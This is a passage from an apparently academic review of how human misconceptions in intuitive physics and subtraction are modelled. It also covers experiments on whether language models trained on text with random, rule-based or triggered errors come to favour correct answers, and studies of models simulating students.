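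Sanborn and colleagues accept that other judgments don't fit so well. For example, people tend to say that the moving block exerts a force and the other only resists, although the two forces are equal. Noise doesn't explain the curved tube problem well either, because it would make people's drawings stray to both sides of the straight path, whereas the usual wrong drawing bends the way the tube did. The model could produce that drawing if it included an expectation that curved motion continues, but that expectation is the misconception itself. By contrast, research on vision supports an expectation of slow movement. Without such independent support, a modeler could explain almost any error by choosing a convenient expectation.

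### A physics engine in the mind

A short formula describes how two blocks collide, but no known formula predicts whether a stack of dishes will topple. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that works like the software that moves objects in video games. It represents the objects in three dimensions and repeatedly applies simple physical rules to work out where they will be a moment later. Because people are unsure exactly where the objects are, the engine runs several times from slightly different starting positions, and a person's answer reflects the average outcome.

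In the first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. Battaglia and colleagues ran ordinary physics software on the same towers. They added uncertainty by introducing an error in each block's position, typically 20% of the length of its shorter side, and a small random push, about as strong as a light tap. People's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with this noisy simulation but only 0.64 with exact physics.

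One tower would stand, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small change in the blocks' positions would bring it down. The noisy simulation predicted that it would almost certainly fall, and people thought it was one of the least stable towers in the set. Their mistake doesn't require a false belief about balance, because expecting the tower to fall is sensible for anyone who can't see exactly where the blocks are.

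Battaglia and colleagues chose the noise settings to match the first set of ratings, so the high correlation partly reflects fitting. The later experiments are better evidence because they used largely the same settings for new questions. When people predicted which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the simulation's for 89% of the towers. In another experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. Their judgments correlated with the simulation's at 0.89 when the direction of the bump was unknown and 0.86 when an arrow showed it. Rules based on visible features, such as a tower's height, fitted people's judgments less well in every experiment.

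The engine also makes errors because it runs only a few simulations per judgment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated about three to seven, based on how much people's ratings varied. If a tower falls in half of all possible runs, at least four out of five runs will have the same outcome 37.5% of the time, so a person will often feel fairly sure of an answer that is due to chance. Averaging over many people removes this variation, so a correlation of 0.92 for averages is weak evidence of how well the model predicts one person's answer.

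### Mistakes that simulation shouldn't produce

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, objected that people make mistakes that noisy simulation can't explain. Someone simulating a scene should keep track of all the objects, get the order of events right and give probabilities that are consistent with each other. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2021), in *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, treat all three as necessary for any simulation account.

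To test the first commitment, researchers gave 100 people 14 questions. For each one, people saw a tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, and chose the picture that showed the result. The three wrong pictures were impossible because blocks were missing, added or altered. The original tower stayed on the screen, so people could have found the answer by checking the blocks. On average, they got 6.33 questions right, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing. They did worse than chance when one block had changed shape.

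People may not have tried to simulate the collapse, since half reported using rules and only 19 described simulating or picturing it without also using rules. Someone might also simulate a collapse well enough to see that the tower will fall, but be unable to recall each block afterwards. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues accept that possibility but find it hard to reconcile with the theory, because the simulation must use each block's shape to work out what the tower does.

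The strongest objection concerns probabilities. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery (2020) and the same colleagues looked for this mistake in physical predictions. They showed 60 people short clips of a pink sphere dropping toward a hole in the grass while a cannonball flew toward the sphere. The clips stopped before the two could meet. For each of eight scenes, people judged how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. At another point, they judged how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

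On average, people gave the single event a probability of 37% and the combination 45%. The difference stayed at about seven points in a second experiment with 180 people, whichever of three wordings they read. In a third experiment, the difference ranged from about four to ten points across three other kinds of scene, including a block tower.

Simulation can't produce this result if people just count outcomes, because every run in which both events happen is also a run in which the sphere lands on the grass. A person who ran five separate simulations for each question might rate the combination higher by chance. But the single event would come out ahead by chance at least as often, so chance can't explain a consistent tendency to rate the combination higher.

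In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) argue more generally against physics engines as models of the mind. One of their examples is a closed can half full of sand. Predicting the path of every grain as someone shakes the can would take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can see that the sand will stay inside.

### Simulating only part of a scene

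Defenders of the physics engine replied that people sometimes simulate only part of a scene. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, suggested that people always simulate the objects a question mentions but sometimes ignore the others. People would therefore simulate both the cannonball and the sphere when asked whether one will hit the other, but might leave out the cannonball when asked only whether the sphere will land on the grass.

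Let H be the event that the cannonball hits the sphere, G the event that the sphere ends up on the grass, and s the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The person's estimate for the single event is then

P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G | H) + (1 – P(H)) × P(G | no H)] + (1 – s) × P(G | no H)

The estimate for the combination is P(H) × P(G | H), since everyone simulates the cannonball. Suppose the sphere is above the hole, the cannonball has a 90% chance of hitting it, and the sphere has an 80% chance of landing on the grass after a hit and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability of the combination is then 72%. Full simulation would give the single event 73%, so the two estimates would be consistent. But if people ignore the cannonball 13% of the time, their average estimate for the single event drops to 65%, seven points below the combination.

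Bass and colleagues estimated the 13% figure from new data, in which 60 people judged 15 scenes. Partial simulation implies that the fallacy should appear only in some scenes, mainly those where a collision is likely and would knock the sphere onto the grass. Across all 15 scenes, people correctly rated the combination lower, by an average of six points, but in the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it nine points higher. The model's differences correlated with people's at 0.91.

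This answers the objection well for the cannonball, but the model relied heavily on people's own ratings of the separate parts, such as the chance of a hit, and predicted how those ratings would combine. Its typical error of 13 points was also larger than the fallacy it was meant to explain, and people committed the fallacy in some scenes where the model predicted little or none. Bass and colleagues did not test the block tower or the other scenes from the third experiment.

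They suggest that partial simulation might also explain why people think an object dropped from an airplane falls straight down, if they leave out its horizontal motion. But people in the Pittsburgh studies left it out only for carried objects, not thrown ones. The model would need a rule for when people ignore horizontal motion, and that rule would be equivalent to a trigger.

### From whether people simulate to when

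By 2025, much of the dispute had turned to when people stop simulating and use something simpler. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, asked 42 students to judge how far someone would have to tilt a cup before marbles fell out. The cups and marbles varied in shape, size and number, giving 54 combinations. The students overestimated the angle when a small tilt was enough and underestimated it when a large one was needed.

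A noisy simulation matched the first error but not the second. Li and colleagues therefore combined it with a linear formula based on four visible features, including the cup's shape and how full it was. In their model, people simulate until the imagined tilting takes too long, then switch to the formula. The combination fitted people's judgments better than simulation alone.

The pattern doesn't prove that people switch methods, because anyone who hedges toward a middling angle will also overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones. But according to Li and colleagues, Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman found in 2024 that people can follow only one moving object at a time in their imagination. This suggests that the capacity for simulation is small, which makes partial simulation more plausible and a full simulation of ten falling blocks much less plausible.

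It is also hard to tell from answers alone whether they come from a simulation or a good set of rules. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a specialized system for physical prediction, but allows that the system could run on rules if they were general enough to cover many kinds of scene.

These revisions make the description of people's errors longer. The first version needed only physics and two noise settings, but a version that fits the later experiments must also specify which objects people leave out, when they stop simulating and what they do instead. Even so, Li and colleagues derived their formula from the correct pouring angles, not from people's answers, so the shortcut is an approximation to the truth that takes little computation.

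### Faulty steps in subtraction

Children's errors in subtraction seem to be mostly not random. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a program that represents written subtraction as a network of small steps. Replacing a correct step with a faulty one, which they called a bug, makes the program give the same wrong answers as a child who uses that faulty method.

One common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so that 253 – 118 gives 145. Another affects borrowing from a zero. In 103 – 45, the child changes the 0 to a 9 but forgets to take 1 from the hundreds column, and gets 158. Each bug determines the exact digits of the wrong answer, so the prediction is much more specific than "the ball's path will curve".

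Brown and Burton, and later Kurt VanLehn, ran programs of this kind on the work of many schoolchildren. A consistent bug, or a combination of a few, accounted for somewhat fewer than half the pupils. Some of the others made only occasional slips, but many made errors that no bug on the list would produce. This is a modest result, given that the skill has fixed rules and schools teach it to everyone in much the same way.

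The bugs were also unstable. When VanLehn tested children again after a short time, many had lost their bug or replaced it with another, and some changed methods in the middle of a test. Brown and VanLehn's explanation, repair theory, was that children improvise when they reach a step they can't do. A child who doesn't know how to borrow from a zero might skip the column, write a zero, or borrow from somewhere else. These repairs may differ from one day to the next even though the gap in the child's knowledge persists.

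An invented example illustrates how much a list of bugs could shorten the description of a pupil's errors. Suppose a pupil gets eight three-digit answers wrong. Copying them out takes about 10 bits each, or 80 bits in all. If the pupil has one of 100 equally common bugs, naming the bug takes 6.6 bits and determines all eight answers. If the pupil instead chooses among four repairs each time, the answers take 16 bits. But if only 40% of these pupils have a stable bug from the list and the others' answers must be copied out in full, the average is about 51 bits, only a little over a third less than without the list.

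### How much of the description is the truth

If errors come from an accurate model with noisy inputs, the shortest description of them includes the true theory. In the collision experiments, a predictor that already has Newton's rule needs just three more numbers to describe people's mistakes. Under BIC, each number would take five or six bits for about 2,000 judgments, so the errors would add fewer than 20 bits to the model. The true theory would therefore be only slightly shorter than the model of the errors, which couldn't be this short without it.

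A list of 100 bugs, at 20 bits each, would take 2,000 bits. The list is this short only because BUGGY describes each bug as a change to the correct method. Writing out 100 complete faulty methods would take far longer. Repair theory shortens the description further by deriving many of the bugs from a few gaps in the correct method and a few ways of improvising. Subtraction errors resemble noisy judgments in this respect, since both take fewer bits to describe once the source of the right answer is known. Not every bug depends on the correct method, though. Always taking the smaller digit from the larger is simpler than borrowing, and a predictor could store that rule by itself.

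When the moving block is light and there is little bounce, most people choose the wrong block, so a good predictor of their judgments has to choose it too, even if it contains Newton's rule. The noisy Newton model would give the correct answer if it were supplied with the exact velocities and its noise were turned off, and specifying those changes takes very few bits. A stored list of errors can't produce correct answers, so a predictor that used one would also need the true method.

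Noisy physics models work best when people watch blocks collide or look at a tower, and text rarely includes the positions and speeds needed to simulate such scenes. Noise also doesn't readily explain why people draw a falling ball's path incorrectly or believe that a species changes because it needs to. A model that predicts written errors therefore still has to learn much of what people get wrong separately from what is true.

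## What language models learn from random, coherent and patterned errors

A language model learns true answers and human errors from the same text, usually with no label to tell them apart. Krestnikov tested whether training alone makes a model favor the true answers by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with invented errors. A program wrote every wrong solution, so the experimenter controlled the form and frequency of the errors.

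The main training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random, so a line that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11. In another, all the errors in each type of problem came from one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Later experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion, which is small by current standards.

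### A comparison that the truth can't lose

Researchers often test a model's preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are split equally among four errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 12.5%. The correct answer is therefore more probable in all four comparisons, even though the model has no preference for it. With N equally common errors, each has a probability of 0.5/N, so the correct answer is more probable than any one of them whenever N is at least two.

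The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on such comparisons. The revised version counts all the errors together:

share of the correct answer = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N))

In the example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%. In the training text, each problem appeared with only one of its possible errors. A model that has memorized which error appeared can give it all of the remaining 50%, while a model that hasn't must spread that 50% over the possible errors. The correct answer's share is the same in both cases.

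The calculation requires a complete list of the errors that could occur. The mathematics problems had 12 possible errors on average, but the list for ordinary prose is far longer. When Krestnikov replaced a single name in Wikipedia paragraphs, there were about 2,800 possible replacements. Even a model trained without false names gave the right name only 5.6% of the total probability, with the rest spread across the alternatives.

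### Random errors and a single false rule

Against random errors, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%. In the older test, the same models preferred the correct answer in 87.4% of pairs, which overstates the preference about fourfold when measured from 50%. The correct answer's share was 59.4% with a second training text, in which each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution but not both.

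This preference makes the models slightly worse at predicting their training text, where exactly half of the solutions are correct. If the share is about the same for every problem, the loss is 0.02 bits per answer, so training creates very little pressure against the preference.

The smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main text, giving the correct answer 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% of the probability, in order of size. These low shares don't mean that they preferred errors, because small models also give probability to answers that never occurred in training. On a related text with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On the second text, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters, so the size at which it appears depends on the material.

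With a single false rule, by contrast, the correct answer's share ranged from 43.5% in the smallest models to 48.8% in the largest. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from length, since the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The models had learned the false rule about as well as the true one.

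They also followed the majority. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong answer. The models were less likely to follow the majority when it consisted of random errors. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share would be 20% if the models copied those proportions, but it was 36.1% for the 86-million-parameter models.

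The result for coherent errors also held in ordinary prose. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", and trained models on a mixture of original and altered paragraphs. The models preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs.

When errors are divided among different wrong answers, they distort the pairwise test, but the correct answer is more likely to be the model's most probable one. This helps anyone who only wants that answer. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions to new problems, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right and those trained on a false rule got 35.5%. A model trained on random errors would therefore seem more truthful to a user, even if both models had only copied the frequencies of right and wrong answers.

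### Errors with a trigger

In another set of experiments, the error depended on the problem. To create the error, the program used the last digit of one number in the problem to pick an entry from a fixed table of ten numbers, then added that entry to the product. If the entry for 7 were 6, for example, the text would give 27 × 14 as 384 instead of 378. A model can learn this pattern and predict the error in a problem it has never seen.

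Krestnikov also tried versions in which the choice depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, and one in which it depended on all the numbers at once. No model learned the last one. The shares below are for new problems and models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, but Krestnikov tried the two- and three-digit versions only on the two smallest sizes.

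| How the text chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a pattern that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers | 47.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |

The preference for the correct answer disappears when the model can learn which error to expect. In the 474-million-parameter models, the correct answer received 65% of the probability split between it and the error that the table selected, so the last row doesn't show a preference for falsehood. Combined with the last row's figure, this implies that about 43% of the probability went to the correct answer, 24% to the selected error and a third to errors that the trigger rules out. These models had only partly learned the trigger, since a model that had fully learned it would split its probability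 evenly between the correct answer and the selected error.

Krestnikov can't tell whether the share fell below 50% because the models moved toward the errors or because they became less confident in the arithmetic. The models with random errors and those with a trigger also trained on different problems. The preference against random errors may also depend on a model's design, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older type had a share of 51.2%, while a newer type of nearly the same size had 56.8%.

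### Claims that the revision withdrew

The first version of the paper reported that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim because the two experiments that had seemed to support it no longer did once the measure was corrected.

One experiment used up to ten false rules, choosing one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the proportion of pairs in which the model preferred the truth from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share stayed at 48%. The other experiment varied the number of entries in a table like the one above from one to 64. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the single error in the text but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the possible errors. The models hadn't learned the longer tables, so they spread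 their probability over many entries, which looked like a preference for the truth when the correct answer was compared with only one error.

A table of 64 numbers takes far more bits to describe than a table of one, so if compression favors truth, the correct answer should have gained, but it didn't. A learnable trigger also makes errors easier to predict and lets them be stored in fewer bits, so the trigger experiments can't show which of these effects matters. Krestnikov therefore treats compression as a possible interpretation of the results, not a demonstrated mechanism.

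The result for a table with one entry doesn't fit the rest. Such a table amounts to a single false rule, which adds the same number to the first multiplication every time, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest models to 55.6% in the largest. This rule corrupts one step and leaves the rest of the solution correct, whereas the other false rules applied throughout a type of problem. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference, so it remains unclear which false rules a model will learn as readily as the truth.

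### From invented errors to human ones

Krestnikov doesn't compare these experiments with human thinking, and no person made any of the errors, so the parallels here are inferred. Random errors may resemble slips, a single false rule may resemble a naive theory, and a learnable trigger may resemble fragments with regular triggers. The pattern that no model learned would correspond to triggers that differ from person to person.

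If the comparison holds, a model trained on human text would slightly favor the truth over random slips, but not over a naive theory or over fragments of knowledge that the same situations trigger in most people. McCloskey's and diSessa's accounts would then have much the same consequence for truthfulness, even though they need different numbers of bits to describe people's misconceptions. Truthfulness would depend on whether the error can be predicted from the question.

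Human errors may not behave so neatly. Evidence from evolution questions and falling objects suggests that triggers predict how often people make an error much better than they predict one person's exact answer. Many human fragments would therefore fall between the one-digit trigger and random errors. The single-rule exception also looks like a subtraction bug, in which one step is faulty and the others are sound. If so, the correct method might have some advantage over bugs even when pupils apply the bugs consistently.

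Repetition, however, can make an error predictable to a language model even if it looks arbitrary to a psychologist. Each of the 5,000 problems had only one wrong solution, but thousands of people may have written about whether heavier things fall faster. A model can learn a popular wrong answer to a familiar question just by seeing it often, even if no theory or trigger lies behind it.

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used errors closer to those of real pupils. Their program solves linear equations with any of 20 mistakes from published catalogs of students' algebra errors. One of these mistakes, multiplying only the first term in parentheses, is the false rule for a(b + c). They further trained three existing models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, after making sure that the models could solve the equations correctly.

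Models trained on one misconception didn't learn which equations it applies to, and they got worse at other equations too, including types in which the misconception can't arise. For most misconceptions, mixing in correct solutions prevented this loss of accuracy, and one correct solution for every four faulty ones could be enough. Training on ten misconceptions together didn't cause the loss. The models learned to reproduce each error, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between different errors helps a model to separate correct from incorrect reasoning.

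These results support one part of the comparison with psychology, since a model can learn an error without learning its trigger. To learn the trigger, it seems to need examples where the misconception doesn't apply, and human text contains many of these. But the program applied each misconception with perfect consistency, unlike the pupils whose subtraction bugs came and went. The models also needed a lot of data. With 80 examples of each misconception, only one of the ten reached 90% accuracy.

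When the training data gave only final answers, the models reproduced the intended error less than 30% of the time, even with up to 1,600 examples. People often state a wrong conclusion without giving their reasoning, so a language model may learn the usual wrong answer to a familiar question but be unable to make the same mistake on a new one.

### Which wrong answers are popular

Early studies tested whether existing models repeat human falsehoods. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular myths. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse. Krestnikov describes the experiments with a single false rule as a controlled version of this finding. In 2024 Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed that a model infers from the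 surrounding text what kind of writer, or persona, produced it, and gives true answers when that persona seems truthful.

Developers have since trained models to give correct answers, which is a problem for researchers who want them to simulate students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models playing students were much too accurate, including one in which a model scored about 99% whichever kind of student it was supposed to be.

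Looking at a model's probabilities avoids some of this difficulty, because they rank the wrong answers even when the model picks the right one. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' probabilities with real students' choices on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. The correlation for the three wrong options was between 0.28 and 0.37 when models chose a letter. It was 0.13 to 0.18 when the researchers measured the probability of the answer's text, which is closer to what a model predicts in ordinary writing.

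When the models chose a wrong answer, it was the students' most popular one about 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Identifying the most popular of three wrong options takes 1.58 bits of information. A model that picks it 59% of the time, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, provides about 0.2 of those bits. The model has clearly learned something about human errors, but researchers still have to ask students to find out which error is common.

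Asking a model to play a student doesn't work much better. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated mathematics students at four skill levels. The simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' on roughly 31% to 47% of the questions, only a little above chance. The simulations did help predict how difficult the questions were, however. Models weaker at mathematics mostly simulated students better.

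When a model simulates a pupil, a description of what the pupil can and can't do is more useful than a general level. Zhou and colleagues used a fraction subtraction test that 536 pupils had taken and listed five skills it required, such as borrowing from a whole number. They told the model which of the five each simulated pupil had mastered, which takes five bits if all combinations are equally common. For one version of Google's Gemini, the correlation between the simulated and real difficulty of the questions was 0.24 with no description, 0.86 with random combinations of skills, and 0.90 when the combinations were as common as among the real pupils.

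As in the subtraction programs, the description lists missing parts of the correct method. But Zhou and colleagues marked each answer only as right or wrong, so a simulated pupil could score well by failing the questions it was supposed to fail, even if it failed them for other reasons.

In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models to predict the wrong answers themselves. They generated examples that link a misconception to the answer it would produce, and kept those in which the two were consistent. Training on these examples made models better at simulating wrong answers from a stated misconception and at inferring the misconception from the answer. This tests whether a model can apply a misconception that someone has already described. It doesn't show whether a student who has one misconception is likely to have another.

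Poor simulation of human errors is also weak evidence that a model hasn't learned them. A model trained to be helpful may have stored a wrong answer but avoid giving it. The studies show what researchers can elicit from a model with a particular method, which may be less than what the model drew on to predict its training text.

### Which errors go together in one person

A model can match the common errors in a class without any information about a particular student. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to model individual people by first training a small model on many people's records and then training it further on one person's. They built 60 such models, one each for 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students.

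In chess, the trained models predicted 51.5% of the players' moves. A specialized program that knew only a player's rating predicted 45.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which saw a description of the player's history, predicted 23.2%. The advantage over GPT-5.4 was much smaller in mathematics, where the trained models matched 63.8% of students' choices and GPT-5.4 matched 61.2%. That is a difference of about 26 out of 990 test answers (66 for each of 15 students). The mathematics score counts correct and incorrect choices together, so it doesn't show how well either method predicted mistakes.

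The same study measured how readily the simulated students corrected themselves after a tutor's explanation, but a model that just solved the problem would also do well on that measure. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a simulated student should give up a wrong answer only when the feedback addresses the misconception behind it. Real misconceptions often survive teaching, so a simulated student that drops one at the first hint probably doesn't model it accurately.

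Binz, Akata and colleagues made Centaur, the largest attempt to predict human behavior in general, by further training a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Converted to bits, the average information needed to encode a choice by a person left out of the training data was 0.63 with Centaur, 0.84 with the original language model and 0.81 with psychologists' own models of each task. Centaur also reproduced the variety of strategies in a population. In one learning task, some of its simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated whatever had been rewarded, and some mixed the two, as people do.

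Critics have questioned whether Centaur models thinking. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, and Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, see its understanding of instructions as a fundamental limitation. A predictor can compress data without thinking as people do, so Pirolli's objection matters more for psychology than for compression. A more basic problem for studying errors that go together is that Centaur's data don't link one person's choices across experiments.

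In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people each complete several of 12 tasks on learning, risk, categories and cooperation. They then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. They also gave the model someone else's choices to check that it was using information about the individual.

The person's own history always worked better, so some tendencies carry over. But it saved only about 0.08 to 0.10 bits per choice in the tasks on cooperation and risk, and 0.03 in those on learning from rewards. It saved about 0.01 in the tasks where people learned categories or estimated values, which most resemble questions with right and wrong answers.

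These small savings could mean that people are inconsistent or that the model misses what is consistent about them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguished these possibilities using a survey of 2,058 people that repeated some of its questions about four weeks later. They first subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only how each person differed from the average. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable between the two occasions. Of those 61 percentage points, 55 were specific to a person's answer to a particular question, and six reflected a general tendency to answer high or low.

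Language models given a detailed description of the person recovered about a tenth of the stable, question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's individual predictions. But the average was based on other people's answers to the same question, which the models mostly didn't have.

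In one dataset, further training on human answers raised the spread of the models' predictions from 63% of the human figure to 93%, but the models then recovered less of what was specific to each person. So even though Centaur's mixture of strategies is realistic, it might not predict the right strategy for each person.

The survey asked mainly about opinions, preferences and personality, so the percentages may not apply to misconceptions. Still, the pattern resembles what Ranney reported about motion problems. People's answers to the same problem were fairly stable after a month, but their answers to related problems matched poorly.

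Simulated people's answers may also be consistent in the wrong way. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 language models with people on work questionnaires. Groups of questions that measured different things in people all reflected a single general tendency in the simulated answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested what it calls decision models and found that the average correlation between questions was close to the human level in most of them (a median of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for people). But the models' answers again followed one general tendency, whereas people's answers were more closely related within a topic than across topics.

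Simulated students would be a poor way to settle whether real students hold naive theories or knowledge in pieces. If a language model gives each simulated student a general level of ability or a single attitude, the simulated errors will look coherent whether or not real students' errors are.

None of these studies tests whether a model can predict which misconceptions go together in one person. A direct test would show the model half of a real student's answers to the Force Concept Inventory and measure how many bits this saves in encoding the wrong answers in the other half. The saving may be small even for an ideal predictor, since the weaker links between wrong answers in the physics data saved very few bits. Most writers also never answer two such questions in the same text, so a model trained on ordinary text has much more to gain from learning which errors are common, and in what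 settings, than from learning how they combine in one person.
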